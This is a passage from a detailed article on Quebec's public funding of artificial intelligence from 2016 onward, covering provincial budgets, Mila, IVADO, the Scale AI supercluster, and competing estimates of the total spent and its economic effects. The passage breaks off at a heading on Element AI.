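# Quebec government funding for artificial intelligence since 2016

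## Why Quebec began to fund an AI cluster, 2016–2017

Since 2017 the government of Quebec has paid for research institutes, business programmes and training that it hopes will make Montreal an international centre of artificial intelligence (AI). The first large commitment was $100 million in the provincial budget of March 2017. Others followed under innovation strategies for 2017–2022 and 2022–2027. The federal government has funded many of the same people and institutions over the same years, so the provincial funding is hard to understand on its own. All amounts are in Canadian dollars.

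### What Montreal had in 2016

Montreal's reputation in AI came from its universities, above all from their work on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at Université de Montréal, founded the research institute Mila in 1993, according to BetaKit's *Québec government invests $36 million to sustain Mila's AI research*. In 2016 it was still called the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, and it has since become a partnership between Université de Montréal and McGill University. In CNW Telbec's *100 millions de dollars pour la création de la grappe québécoise* (2017), a press release from the Quebec premier's office announcing a spending programme, officials counted more than 150 researchers and doctoral students at the two universities in fields related to deep learning. They called this the largest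 university concentration in the world but gave no source for the ranking.

IVADO, the Institute for Data Valorisation, was the other important institution. It began as an alliance of Université de Montréal and its two affiliated schools, Polytechnique Montréal (engineering) and HEC Montréal (business). By the time of a later federal grant, it also listed Université Laval and McGill as partners (IVADO, 2023). Its field is wider than Mila's, covering data science and operational research (the mathematics of planning and scheduling) as well as AI, and it brings companies together with academics. In its March 2017 budget documents, *The Québec Economic Plan* (2017), the Gouvernement du Québec said IVADO had nearly 900 data scientists, 150 of them researchers.

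Polytechnique Montréal has credited a federal grant with enabling IVADO's founding. On 6 September 2016 the federal government celebrated awards totalling $900 million to 13 institutions from the Canada First Research Excellence Fund, which makes large grants to universities in fields where they could lead the world. A panel of Canadian and foreign scientists had judged an open competition, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Bibeau announces $213,187,000 to transform research at Université de Montréal* (2016). The fund's list of recipients gives Université de Montréal $93,562,000 over seven years for a project called "Data Serving Canadians", $170,000 less than the largest award in the round. Polytechnique Montréal announced that Bengio would lead the project.

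Large technology companies arrived within months. On 21 November 2016 Google announced $4.5 million over three years for the work of eight AI researchers in Montreal, including Bengio, and a deep-learning research centre led by Hugo Larochelle. Microsoft bought Maluuba, a Montreal start-up working on language understanding, and in January 2017 announced that it aimed to double the company's size within two years. It also promised $6 million to Université de Montréal and $1 million to McGill over five years. The two companies' research gifts totalled $11.5 million, about an eighth of the federal grant to IVADO. Their laboratories were probably more important than the gifts, but were a mixed blessing for the universities because the companies wanted to hire deep-learning researchers as well as work with them.

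In Canada, the provinces are responsible for education and supply most of the universities' public operating money, while the federal government pays for a large part of university research through three granting agencies. Quebec also has three research councils of its own. Both governments subsidise companies, and a firm can often receive money from both.

Quebec had been subsidising technology companies through its tax system long before 2017. It introduced a research and development tax credit in 1983, and by 2017 the rate was 30% for small and medium-sized businesses and 14% for large ones. Companies could also claim the federal credit. Since 1987 the province had also exempted foreign researchers and experts from provincial income tax, fully for two years and then by a decreasing amount until the fifth. A company laboratory in Montreal could therefore draw on public money before the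 province had any AI programme.

### The $100 million in the provincial budget

On 28 March 2017, Quebec's finance minister, Carlos Leitão, presented a budget with more than $830 million in additional research and innovation measures by 2021–22 (Gouvernement du Québec, *A Forward-Looking Economy for All Regions of Québec*, 2017). Of this, $100 million was to create an "artificial intelligence super-cluster". A cluster is a concentration of companies, universities and investors in one field and one place. The government expected the super-cluster to make Montreal a leading hub for research, training and technology transfer, and for products that use large data sets to help people make decisions.

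The budget named five areas of work. The first was attracting and keeping talent at a time of strong demand for deep-learning skills. The second was maintaining a critical mass of senior AI researchers in Quebec, so that younger ones would make their careers there and industry would take an interest. The third was creating an environment in which scientific advances become products, and the fourth was helping start-ups, including by improving access to risk capital and encouraging graduate students to found companies. The last was the "acceptability and social impact" of AI, which meant making sure that experts and citizens discussed issues such as confidentiality. The budget gave no amounts for the individual areas, so it did not specify how much would go to research and how much to companies.

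The yearly schedule is odd for a five-year plan. The Gouvernement du Québec charged $50 million of the $100 million to the 2016–17 fiscal year, which ended three days after the budget speech. It planned nothing for 2017–18 or 2018–19, $15 million in each of 2019–20 and 2020–21, and $20 million in 2021–22. The likely reason is that the government was forecasting a $250 million surplus for 2016–17, and charging a grant to that year used some of the surplus without affecting the next two budgets. The charge shows when the government recorded the grant, and the recipient can spend the money later. Still, the government recorded half of the total before anyone had written a plan for it.

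### Ottawa's budget, six days earlier

The federal government had presented its own budget on 22 March, with two programmes directly relevant to Montreal. The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy included $125 million to strengthen research in Montreal, Toronto–Waterloo and Edmonton. The Innovation Superclusters Initiative (the supercluster programme) was worth $950 million over five years, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Growing Montréal's economy through innovation* (2017), issued for a speech to the city's technology industry that April. Most of the supercluster money was not new either. According to McMaster University's *Federal investments focus on building Canada's prosperity*, $800 million had been in the 2016 federal budget, and Ottawa moved the remaining $150 million from transit and green infrastructure.

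Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, gave the strategy's $125 million to CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (ISED, *Evaluation of Innovation, Science and Economic Development (ISED) Canada funding to CIFAR*). CIFAR in turn supported three institutes: Mila, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton and the new Vector Institute in Toronto. In return, Smith (2017) reported, the three were to hire more scientists, do more research and train more students. For Vector, *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (Department of Finance Canada, 2017) also mentioned graduate training and participation in national activities. Much of the support goes to individual researchers who hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which come with research funding (Mila, *Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*). CIFAR announced the first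 29 chairs in 2018. The strategy's first phase ran until 2022 (ISED, *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*).

It is unclear how much of the $125 million went to Mila. The 2017 federal announcements gave only a total for the whole programme. An equal three-way split would have given Mila about $42 million, but nothing in the announcements suggests the split was equal, and some of the money paid for national activities that CIFAR ran itself. Like Quebec, Ottawa charged its AI money to the fiscal year that was ending; Research Money's *Budget 2017 Innovation Measures* lists the full $125 million under 2016–17.

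Quebec may have designed its $100 million partly to attract federal money. In *Quebec Budget opens provincial coffers with $834M to stimulate research and innovation*, trade reporter Henderson (2017) read the measure as a signal that Quebec would take part in the federal AI strategy and intended to apply for supercluster money. The shared word "super-cluster" also suggests this, as does the provincial budget's $40 million for the genomics funder Génome Québec, which the government openly justified as a way to improve its chances in a federal competition.

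For AI, however, the Gouvernement du Québec gave no such reason. Its budget chapter on the super-cluster cites the 2016 grant to IVADO as proof of Montreal's standing and mentions neither of the new federal programmes. The committee that was to guide the cluster was instructed to multiply the public investment by canvassing private firms. The timing is also ambiguous. Quebec's budget plan used data available on 13 March, nine days before the federal budget, but most of the federal cluster money had been public knowledge for a year. A province that wanted a share of it had good reason to commit its own money first. Quebec may well have reasoned this way, but that is an inference.

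Rivalry among the provinces probably also mattered. Regional lobbies were active while Ottawa put the AI strategy together, according to an interview in The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?*, and all three hubs also received significant provincial funding. Ontario's premier appeared with the federal finance minister at the launch of the Vector Institute, two days after Quebec's budget. Quebec's chief scientist, Rémi Quirion, told Henderson that the super-cluster would encourage the two provinces to both compete and collaborate.

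### The SQRI and the same $100 million

In May 2017 the Quebec government published its research and innovation strategy for 2017–2022, the *Stratégie québécoise de la recherche et de l'innovation* (SQRI). Its main aim was to place Quebec among the ten leaders in research and innovation in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, by 2022. It also aimed to make Quebec one of the most innovative societies in the world by 2030.

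The strategy's indicators show that the government saw the problem in business research. Research spending by Quebec's universities was 0.90% of gross domestic product in 2014, which ranked third against OECD countries, while research spending by its businesses was 1.28% in 2013, which ranked fourteenth. The government accordingly set three objectives: to develop talent, to increase research capacity, and to speed up the transfer of research into products. It placed the AI super-cluster under the third objective, where it accounted for $100 million of the $184.9 million in new measures, and presented it as an "inspiring project" alongside a sawmill of the future. The cluster was a slightly awkward fit for that objective, because the first two of its five areas of work were about keeping researchers and the government planned to build it around IVADO, a university consortium.

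The SQRI included $585 million for its own measures by 2021–22: $180 million for research in higher education, $115 million for research organisations, $190 million for innovation and young scientists, and $100 million for the AI super-cluster. All four items were already in the March budget, so the strategy added no new money for AI to what the government had committed two months earlier. Of the $585 million, the government had charged $165 million to 2016–17, including the $50 million for AI.

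In the same weeks, ministers cited several larger totals. Each was a planned amount for the period to 2021–22 and included the AI money.

| Announced total | What it contains |
|---|---|
| $585 million | The SQRI's own measures, including $100 million for AI |
| More than $830 million | The above, plus additional funding under other strategies, such as life sciences and forestry |
| About $2.8 billion | The above, plus existing ministry budgets and research infrastructure |
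| About $5.4 billion | The above, plus an estimated $2.6 billion in tax relief for research and innovation |

### The steering committee

On 15 May 2017 Premier Philippe Couillard's government announced a steering committee, the Comité d'orientation de la grappe en intelligence artificielle, to decide what the cluster should be. Its main task was to write a strategic plan to stimulate research in AI and operational research, the creation of companies and the use of AI across Quebec. It was also to help define "a uniquely Quebec vision" of the field, as HEC Montréal's *Quebec Investing to Stimulate Research and Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) put it in English. It delivered its recommendations, the 2018 roadmap, a year later.

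The March budget had made Université de Montréal responsible for hosting the committee, at least initially, in partnership with industry and the other universities active in AI. The university's rector, Guy Breton, became co-chair with Pierre Boivin, head of the investment firm Claridge.

Seven of the twelve members came from business. Besides Boivin, they included a partner at the venture capital firm iNovia, the chief executive of the software company Coveo, a vice-president of the Caisse de dépôt et placement du Québec, which invests the province's public pension money, and Patrick Pichette, a company director. The other five held senior posts at universities, two at Université de Montréal and one each at Polytechnique, HEC and McGill. Four of the five came from the institutions that had founded IVADO, and the member from HEC, Robert Gagné, chaired IVADO's board. Bengio attended as an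 observer for Mila, with IVADO's director general, Gilles Savard, the McGill computer scientist Doina Precup and two assistant deputy ministers from the economy ministry.

Critics later objected to this composition. There was an obvious practical case for it, since few people outside these institutions and companies knew the field well. But several members were helping to plan public spending from which their own organisations stood to receive money. The premier's office said in a CNW Telbec release that Quebec had already granted IVADO $14.9 million, but did not give the period or say whether the sum came out of the $100 million.

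### A call for more

Four months after the steering committee began its work, a second group of advisers told the government that $100 million was too little. The premier had set up this group, the Conseil consultatif sur l'économie et l'innovation, in October 2016 under the business leader Monique Leroux. It had 32 members by its own count, or 27 by the government's. In the last of the twelve recommendations it published on 25 September 2017, the council urged Quebec to create the largest AI ecosystem in North America (Conseil consultatif sur l'économie et l'innovation, 2017).

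The council argued that Quebec's lead was real but fragile because it depended on a few dozen people. It wanted the province to raise its investment above $100 million and extend it from five years to ten. The budget had not specified how to divide the money, so the council proposed spending 80% of the larger sum on research and putting 20% into public-private funds that would invest in start-ups and keep expanding companies under Quebec ownership. It also proposed undergraduate and technical training so that ordinary companies could soon use AI, and research into AI's social effects, with plans to retrain workers who might lose out.

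Another of its recommendations gives a reason for caution about the 80%. Quebec already spent more on research and development, relative to the size of its economy, than any other part of Canada, but the council still did not consider Quebec's economy one of the world's most innovative. It blamed an unproductive relationship between companies and applied research centres. If the council was right, more money for AI research would not by itself produce more AI companies, which is presumably why it combined that money with investment funds and training.

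The report gave no amount for the larger investment and left the cost of its proposals for later talks with the government. The government replied the same day in *Dépôt du rapport du Conseil consultatif sur l'économie et l'innovation* (Cabinet du premier ministre du Québec, 2017). It welcomed the recommendations and put the economy minister, Dominique Anglade, in charge of a unit to follow up on them, but announced no additional money for AI.

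## The 2018 roadmap and the Scale AI supercluster, 2018–2019

The steering committee submitted its plan on 27 May 2018, and the economy minister, Dominique Anglade, presented it in Montreal on 21 June. It was titled *Stratégie pour l'essor de l'écosystème québécois en intelligence artificielle*, roughly "strategy for the growth of Quebec's AI ecosystem". It had five "strategic orientations" and a dozen main recommendations, according to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Rapport du Comité d'orientation de la grappe en intelligence artificielle* (2018). The plan kept the advisory council's goal, set in September 2017, of creating the largest AI ecosystem in North America.

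Ottawa had picked an AI supercluster for Montreal in February, and Quebec had promised in its March budget to help pay for it. In its roadmap, the committee was therefore partly endorsing choices that ministers had already made.

### The twelve recommendations

Sehi (2023) lists the recommendations under their five orientations. In shortened form they are:

| Orientation | Recommendations |
|---|---|
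| University research | 1. Attract more researchers in fields where Quebec could lead the world. 2. Secure a supply of good graduate students from Quebec and abroad. |
| Talent | 3. Set up a "talent watch" to track needs and gaps in digital skills. 4. Help colleges and universities update their courses. 5. Promote mathematical literacy and wider access to science. |
| Business adoption | 6. Help Quebec's AI companies, especially start-ups, to grow and stay in Quebec. 7. Support private companies that will use AI. 8. Make the government and state-owned companies exemplary users. |
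| Responsible AI | 9. Sustain existing work on responsible AI and prepare to bring any emerging consensus into public policy. |
| Support structures | 10. Give researchers and companies access to computing power and expertise. 11. Create a permanent body, "IA Québec", to monitor the field and coordinate its members. 12. Build a common showcase of the resources available. |

The largest known request was for the research institutes, though accounts of it differ. *Financer l'intelligence artificielle, quelles retombées économiques et sociales pour le Québec ?* (Lomazzi, Lavoie-Moore and Gélinas, 2019), a critical paper for the think tank IRIS, puts the request at an additional $100 million for IVADO to share with Mila. *Artificial Intelligence in Quebec* (Colleret and Gingras, 2020) puts it at $80 million over five years to create and run Mila, which would also carry out the strategy in Montreal.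 Both could be right if the other $20 million was for IVADO, but that is a guess.

The committee wanted more generous subsidies and tax credits for companies, and Lomazzi and colleagues reported that it also wanted subsidies to cover commercialisation as well as research. Lomazzi and colleagues objected to the eighth recommendation because the government would be buying products whose development it had already funded. That description is fair, although a first large customer may help a young company more than another grant would.

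### What followed

Most of the roadmap's recommendations were eventually carried out, according to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Investissements publics favorisant le développement et le déploiement responsables de l'IA* (2023). The council's evidence is a list of provincial grants, which shows that Quebec funded the kinds of things the roadmap recommended, but not that it did so because of the roadmap. Several of the measures predate the roadmap.

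The research observatory on the social effects of AI is one of these. Quebec's universities discussed it at a workshop in March 2018. In May the provincial research councils and the economy ministry opened a call for proposals and planned to announce the winner by the end of the year, according to the Scientifique en chef du Québec (2018). The observatory became OBVIA, the Observatoire international sur les impacts sociétaux de l'IA et du numérique, and the research councils funded it with $7.5 million over five years. Marie-Josée Hébert, a vice-rector of Université de Montréal, was one of its public supporters, and the Fonds de recherche du Québec also identified her as a member of the steering committee.

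Lomazzi and colleagues considered the observatory a substitute for regulation and quoted a minister who had said its function was to reassure the public. They had a point, since OBVIA could study companies' use of AI but had no power to restrain it. But research councils fund research and cannot write laws, so the complaint is better directed at the government than at OBVIA.

The first recruitment money was mostly federal. In 2018 and 2019 CIFAR gave research chairs to 20 people affiliated with Mila. Colleret and Gingras found that CIFAR classed nine of these chairs as hiring and eleven as retention. Nine of the 20 people also had a position at a company such as Google, Facebook or Element AI, a Montreal start-up that Bengio co-founded. Colleret and Gingras thought it odd for public money to support work at some of the world's richest companies. The usual defence is that these people would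 otherwise leave the universities, which is plausible but, as the two researchers noted, often impossible to check. Quebec's contribution was small at first. In April 2019 its research councils announced three chairs with IVADO, each worth $500,000 over five years, and that year's budget included a larger recruitment fund.

Quebec also promised support for start-ups before the roadmap. Its March 2018 budget included $5 million over five years for each of two programmes at HEC Montréal, Creative Destruction Lab and NextAI, which mentor founders and help them find investors. The province committed $12.5 million to computing power in 2018. The same year, Ottawa announced $572 million over five years for digital research infrastructure across Canada, not only for AI.

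The permanent coordinating body took longest to set up. Forum IA Québec, a non-profit organisation with provincial support, dates from 2020, two years after the committee proposed a similar body. It commissioned studies of the industry and of the economic effects of public investment, and by October 2023 it had become part of the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec. The common showcase was also created, as a website called Vitrine IA Québec, which listed more than 550 companies offering AI products and services in 2023.

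### How Scale AI works

Much of the early money for business adoption went through Scale AI. On 15 February 2018 the federal innovation minister, Navdeep Bains, announced at Polytechnique Montréal that it would receive part of the $950 million supercluster programme. Daily Hive (2018) reported that Optel, a Quebec City company, led the bid with more than 80 partners. The bid proposed using AI in supply chains, for example to forecast demand, plan stock and schedule deliveries. *Les technologies et les politiques publiques* (2020) describes this as combining two of the province's strengths, AI and logistics.

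After the selection, Ottawa and the five winning groups spent months negotiating contracts before money became available, and no supercluster unveiled a project until March 2019, according to Hemmadi (2020), in *Ottawa’s superclusters unlikely to hit goals for job creation, GDP growth*. Scale AI's agreement, worth up to $230 million, came on 6 December 2018. The federal government predicted that it would create more than 16,000 jobs over ten years. By March 2020, Ottawa had spent $30 million on the five superclusters, compared with the $104 million it had expected to spend by then, according to the Parliamentary Budget Officer's *The Innovation Superclusters Initiative* (2020).

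The private sector must contribute at least one dollar for every dollar of federal funding, according to the Government of Canada's *SCALE.AI va de l'avant avec ses premiers projets* (2019). Scale AI applies this rule by paying only part of the cost of each project.

Applicants first submit a project outline, which Scale AI's staff check for eligibility. Under the draft rules in Scale AI's *Project Submission Guide* (2019), a project must have more than one participant, including at least one company with fewer than 500 employees. It must also fit one of five categories: adopting AI in supply chains, selling AI products for them, helping small companies grow, training workers, or building collaborations. A senior executive of each applicant must confirm that the company would not have made the same investment without the funding. This is a weak test, because a company that wants the money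 has an incentive to confirm this even if it is untrue.

The participants then submit a detailed proposal and get approval from their own executives. An independent committee evaluates proposals on how much the partners collaborate, how they use AI, what smaller companies contribute and how far the companies could develop, according to Scale AI (2019). Scale AI's board makes the final decision.

Once a project is approved, Scale AI reimburses up to 40% of eligible expenses, according to the current terms in its *Industry-led projects*. Under the 2019 draft, wages, subcontractors, software, equipment and travel are eligible, while overhead, taxes and money spent before approval are not. Contributions in kind, such as licences or the use of premises, can make up at most a quarter of eligible costs. A university cannot claim for its own contribution, but its work is eligible if a company hires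 it as a subcontractor.

The first four projects, announced in June 2019, were consistent with the 40% limit. Scale AI's share was $2 million of the $5.1 million total budget, or 39%.

### One project in numbers

In January 2020 Scale AI announced ten more projects, including one by Ravel by CF, a digital retail organisation linked to the shopping-centre owner Cadillac Fairview. Ravel planned AI tools to help shoppers search for products, receive recommendations and find their way around, along with tools for supply chains and deliveries. The total budget was $13 million, of which Scale AI promised $4.8 million, or 37%, leaving $8.2 million for the participants to provide (Scale AI, 2020). If Scale AI reimbursed eligible costs at the full 40% rate, $12 million of the budget was eligible.

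Only two of the five kinds of tool have much to do with supply chains in the ordinary sense, so Scale AI seems to have interpreted its field broadly. One of Ravel's three partners was Coveo, whose chief executive had sat on the steering committee, an indication of how small Quebec's AI industry was.

Scale AI committed about $27 million to the ten projects, with $22.6 million from the federal government and $4.2 million from Quebec. It did not say how much of Ravel's $4.8 million came from each government. Air Canada received the most, $12 million for two projects, which was almost 45% of the money, although every project had to involve a smaller company.

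### Quebec's contribution

Quebec promised Scale AI $60 million over five years in its March 2018 budget and confirmed the sum on 6 December, the day of the federal agreement. According to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Intelligence artificielle* (2018), $20 million was for companies' supply-chain projects, which had to take place in Quebec. The other $40 million was for the activities of Scale AI and IVADO Labs, which helps companies carry out such projects. In June 2019 Scale AI said its share of the $60 million was $30 million, which suggests that IVADO Labs was to receive the rest.

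The provincial labour ministry added $23.4 million for training in July 2019, payable until 2023. This was half the cost of a $46.8 million programme, according to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Intelligence artificielle* (2019). The programme would first train about 50 specialists to teach companies how to use AI, then offer standard courses to more than 20,000 workers through universities, colleges and private trainers. The ministry's money brought provincial support for Scale AI's activities to $83.4 million until 2023, according to Scale AI's *Investments of $29 million*. If IVADO Labs did receive $30 million of that, Scale AI's own part was about $53 million.

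Quebec's $60 million for Scale AI, a federal cluster, was probably not meant to secure more federal money. Ottawa had already chosen Scale AI when Quebec announced the funding. Scale AI also did not count provincial funds towards the industry match, so Quebec's contribution could not attract matching federal money. The Parliamentary Budget Officer described the match more loosely, as including contributions from other levels of government.

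More likely, Quebec wanted more of the benefits. Scale AI has its headquarters in Montreal, but it takes applications from across Canada, and its federal money could go to a company in Ontario or Alberta. The province said the $60 million was meant to maximise the project's benefits in Quebec, and the condition on the $20 million directly served that purpose. The money for IVADO Labs probably did too, by giving Quebec companies a nearby adviser to help them develop projects.

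### Who paid for what

Ottawa broadly paid for research chairs and companies' projects, while Quebec paid for institutes, training and help with adoption. This division holds fairly well for research. Mila's share of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which the 2017 announcements had not specified, was $44 million, and CIFAR spent most of the strategy's money on chairs. Quebec's support was meant to build and run the institute where the chairholders worked. Both governments still funded Mila, which received about $14.5 million from the two combined in the year to March 2019, as Colleret and Gingras found in its accounts.

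The division was much less clear for companies. Federal and provincial money went into the same pool of Scale AI projects. Training was one of Scale AI's categories and also the purpose of the labour ministry's grant. Quebec also supported IVADO Labs, which advised on two of the first four projects that Ottawa was helping to fund. According to Colleret and Gingras, companies doing research with Scale AI could also claim a provincial tax credit.

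Quebec's $20 million overlapped with the federal award, but because that award was capped, the provincial money could support projects that Scale AI would otherwise have had to refuse. If a Quebec project would have won federal money anyway, however, the provincial contribution only left more federal money for projects elsewhere. The published totals don't show which happened more often.

### The change of government

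In October 2018, less than four months after Anglade presented the roadmap, the Liberals lost the provincial election to the Coalition avenir Québec (CAQ). Colleret and Gingras write that the defeat nullified the Liberals' AI promises of that year, which exceeded $100 million, but they also report that the CAQ honoured the largest, $60 million for Scale AI. The CAQ also confirmed the Liberals' earlier commitment to Mila.

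On 15 August the Liberal cabinet had already authorised the $20 million for projects, with up to $5 million for 2018–19 and $15 million for 2019–20, according to the Gazette officielle du Québec (2018). The minister still had to sign a funding agreement, so the new CAQ government probably could have backed out. Two months after the election, its economy minister, Pierre Fitzgibbon, announced the full $60 million alongside Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. Fitzgibbon said AI might open a new chapter in Quebec's economic history, much as Anglade had spoken of a technological revolution in June. The CAQ's first budget, in March 2019, promised more than $329 million for AI over five years, well over three times the Liberals' initial commitment in 2017.

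## Where the money went and what it achieved, 2019–2022

Finance minister Eric Girard presented the CAQ's first budget on 21 March 2019. It allocated $329.3 million to AI, nearly half of the $708.9 million for innovation (Henderson, 2019, *CAQ delivers “pragmatic” inaugural Budget with a focus on artificial intelligence*). As the Liberals had done in 2017, the government charged much of the money to a fiscal year about to end. It recorded $100 million in 2018–19, when it had a $2.5 billion surplus, and spread the remaining $229.3 million over the next five years.

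### The 2019 budget

The Government of Québec's *Budget 2019-2020* (2019) divides the money as follows:

| Measure | Planned amount | Fiscal years |
|---|---|---|
| IVADO Labs | $35 million | 2018–19 |
| Mila | $32.5 million | 2018–19 |
| Prompt | $17.5 million | 2018–19 |
| Scale AI | $15 million | 2018–19 |
| Use of AI by companies and public bodies | $65 million | 2019–20 to 2023–24 |
| Attracting researchers | $38 million | 2019–20 to 2023–24 |
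| Training | $12.5 million | 2019–20 to 2023–24 |
| Computing power | $34.5 million | 2019–20 to 2023–24 |
| Technologies that support AI | $79.3 million | 2019–20 to 2023–24 |

Much of the money in the first four grants was for companies, although the budget describes the grants as support for research. IVADO Labs was to pay part of the cost of AI projects in any industry, while Scale AI's grant was only for supply chains. Prompt, a non-profit, funds research that companies carry out with universities and other partners. Mila was to train students, work with smaller companies and help found new ones.

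The first seven measures, which are specifically for AI, total $215.5 million. It is less clear whether spending on computing power should count as AI funding. AI research needs a great deal of computing power, and the government said Quebec was already short of it, so it planned to house and run new machines and to match any federal money for buying them. The "technologies that support AI" are less closely related to AI. They include research chairs at Université de Sherbrooke, access to a quantum computer, and equipment for making electronic and photonic components, all of which Quebec might have wanted even if it had no interest in AI.

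The government also planned $68.5 million for buildings and equipment in its ten-year infrastructure plan, $20 million for computing and $48.5 million for supporting technologies. This brings the total to $397.8 million, of which 54% was for AI itself, 14% for computing and 32% for supporting technologies.

### Adding up Quebec's commitments

In October 2023 the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, a government advisory body, published a list of provincial AI funding. It put the 2019 budget at $402.1 million, which is $4.3 million more than the budget and infrastructure plan together, and did not explain the difference. The full list is:

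| Recipient or purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI, computing and supporting technologies in the 2019 budget | $402.1 million |
| AI under the second innovation strategy (SQRI2), 2022–2027 | $125 million |
| Scale AI, IVADO Labs and the INVEST.AI programme, from the economy ministry | $95 million |
| Scale AI training, from the labour ministry | $23.4 million |
| CRIM, a computer research centre in Montreal | $20 million |
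| NextAI and Creative Destruction Lab | $10 million |
| OBVIA, the observatory on AI's social effects | $7.5 million |
| An international AI organisation in Montreal | $5 million |
| IVADO, under the digital economy plan | $3.4 million |
| **Total of the list** | **$691.4 million** |

Adding the original $100 million from 2017 gives $791.4 million, close to the Conseil's own total of "some $800 million".

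The $35 million for IVADO Labs in 2019 may be included in both the $95 million and the $402.1 million. That $35 million and the $60 million promised to Scale AI and IVADO Labs in 2018 add up to exactly $95 million.

Mila's $32.5 million is another possible overlap. Colleret and Gingras considered it part of the $100 million from 2017, because the CAQ had told Radio-Canada it would honour that commitment. Scale AI's $15 million matches an instalment the Liberal cabinet had already authorised in 2018. The evidence for these two overlaps is weaker, since the budget presents both as new measures and the 2017 schedule had no payment in 2018–19. Removing all three would reduce the total to about $709 million.

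The list also mixes past and future spending. The SQRI2 money could be used until 2027, and the 2019 infrastructure plan ran until 2029. Excluding the SQRI2 money, Quebec's commitments totalled between about $584 million and $666 million, depending on the overlaps. The Conseil did not say how much of this the government had paid out.

### Why the totals disagree

Other researchers arrived at very different totals for public funding of AI in Quebec. The highest came from the think tank IRIS, which said in a March 2019 press release that the two governments had put more than $2 billion into AI since 2016, not counting tax credits. In a study published in March 2022, the consultancy PwC put their combined investment at $800 million.

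| Source | Total | Who paid | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, 2019 | Over $2 billion | Quebec and Ottawa | Since 2016 |
| Colleret and Gingras, 2020 | $960.3 million | Quebec, Ottawa and the Caisse | Announced since 2016 |
| PwC, 2022 | $800 million | Quebec and Ottawa | 2017–2021 |
| Conseil de l'innovation, 2023 | About $800 million | Quebec | 2017 onwards, including plans to 2027 |

The gap between the IRIS and PwC figures comes mostly from the territory they cover. In the study behind the press release, Lomazzi and colleagues counted the entire $950 million supercluster programme, although Scale AI received only $230 million of it. They also counted all $125 million of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, of which Mila's share was $44 million, and $572 million for research computing across Canada. Counting only Scale AI's and Mila's shares of these programmes, and none of the computing money,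 reduces their total to between $800 million and $870 million. This range is slightly too low, because researchers in Quebec used some of the computing money. The study also defined AI broadly, including $67 million from Quebec for a 5G telecommunications project.

Colleret and Gingras counted federal money by recipient, which avoids this problem. But their total includes about $132 million that the provincial government and the Caisse de dépôt et placement, Quebec's public pension investor, put into one company, Element AI. Such an investment may earn a profit or lose everything, so it is odd to add it to grants.

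The two $800 million figures match only by coincidence. According to the Conseil, which cites PwC's study, Ottawa had put $500 million into AI in Quebec since 2018. If PwC used the same figure in its total, the province's share was only about $300 million by 2021. The Conseil's provincial total is much larger because it includes later years and money the government had promised but not yet paid.

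### What PwC and Tortoise found

Forum IA Québec, whose mission is to promote the AI industry, commissioned the two main studies of what the funding achieved. PwC's Montreal office and Tortoise Media, a British news company that ranks countries on AI, carried them out in autumn 2021.

PwC estimated the economic activity that resulted from public support for AI research and companies. In Forum IA Québec's *Two studies confirm Quebec's place at the forefront of AI development* (2022), the organisation summarised the results for 2017–2021:

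- The $800 million in public funding increased Quebec's gross domestic product by $1.9 billion.
- It supported an average of more than 3,000 well-paid jobs a year.
- It generated more than $400 million in tax revenue.

On these figures, each public dollar added about $2.40 to the economy, and the governments had recovered about half of their money in taxes by 2021.

Forum IA Québec presented these as effects of the funding but described no comparison with what would have happened without it. Google and Microsoft had announced their Montreal investments before Quebec's first AI budget, and some of the researchers would have had jobs anyway. If the governments had spent the $800 million on something else, that would also have produced wages and taxes. The $1.9 billion is therefore better read as activity connected with the funding than as a net gain. But it leaves out any benefits after 2021,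 which could be large if the research or training paid off slowly.

Forum IA Québec also credited the public money with "a substantial leverage effect", because AI companies attracted $1.5 billion in venture capital over the same years. Some of that capital was probably also public. Element AI raised more than $330 million in two rounds, about $132 million of it from the Caisse and the Quebec government.

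Tortoise ranked Quebec seventh in the world on 143 indicators, just behind South Korea and Germany and ahead of France and Israel. Quebec was fifth for research, sixth for government strategy and seventh for creating and financing companies. It did worse on infrastructure, such as supercomputers, and on working conditions for the industry, such as the speed of visas for skilled workers.

This was the first time Tortoise had examined a province or state in its index, so it compared Quebec with countries rather than with Ontario or California. A province with one strong city may look better in such a comparison than a country that includes many weaker regions. Government strategy also counts towards the score, so a well-funded AI policy could raise Quebec's ranking regardless of what the policy achieved. Quebec's position was strong in 2021, but Tortoise had not ranked it in 2016, so the result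 does not show how much of that position was due to public money.

### Who benefits from the research?

Lomazzi and colleagues had made the main economic case against the spending in 2019, arguing first that its returns were very uncertain. The premier's advisory council had supported its call for more AI funding with the highest available forecasts, including one from PwC. PwC's forecast of AI's contribution to the world economy in 2030 was about 400 times the consultancy Tractica's forecast for 2025.

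The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two forecasts cover different years and measure different things. Tractica predicted revenue, while PwC predicted growth in the whole economy, and a technology can be worth far more to its users than it earns for its sellers. But Lomazzi and colleagues were right that a global forecast provides little information about Quebec's share, and they found no convincing estimate of that share in government documents.

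Their second concern was that foreign companies would take most of the gains. Large technology companies had bought 216 AI start-ups by February 2018, and Google, Microsoft and Facebook all had laboratories in Montreal, where they could watch for promising ones. In this pattern, the public pays for the early, risky research, and a multinational buys the few companies that succeed.

Patents could make this worse because they give their owners a temporary monopoly. A foreign company that bought or developed a patented invention based on publicly funded research could charge Quebec companies to use it. The large firms could also use open university research while keeping their own code and data private.

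Most of the evidence for this concern comes from the global industry. Lomazzi and colleagues did not count the patents that resulted from Quebec-funded research or identify who owned them. They also acknowledged that the AI strategy was less favourable to foreign companies than the tax credits that brought Ubisoft, the French video game company, to Montreal in the 1990s.

A Quebec manufacturer that becomes more productive with AI benefits even if an American company owns the software, and the 2018 roadmap recommended supporting companies that use AI as well as those that make it. But this benefit depends on companies using AI, and in 2021 few did. The Conseil cites a Statistics Canada survey from that year in which 5% of Quebec companies used AI, slightly more than in any other province. In another 2021 survey, 13% of Quebec manufacturers said they used AI to some extent, but only 3% said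 they used it a lot.

### Element AI

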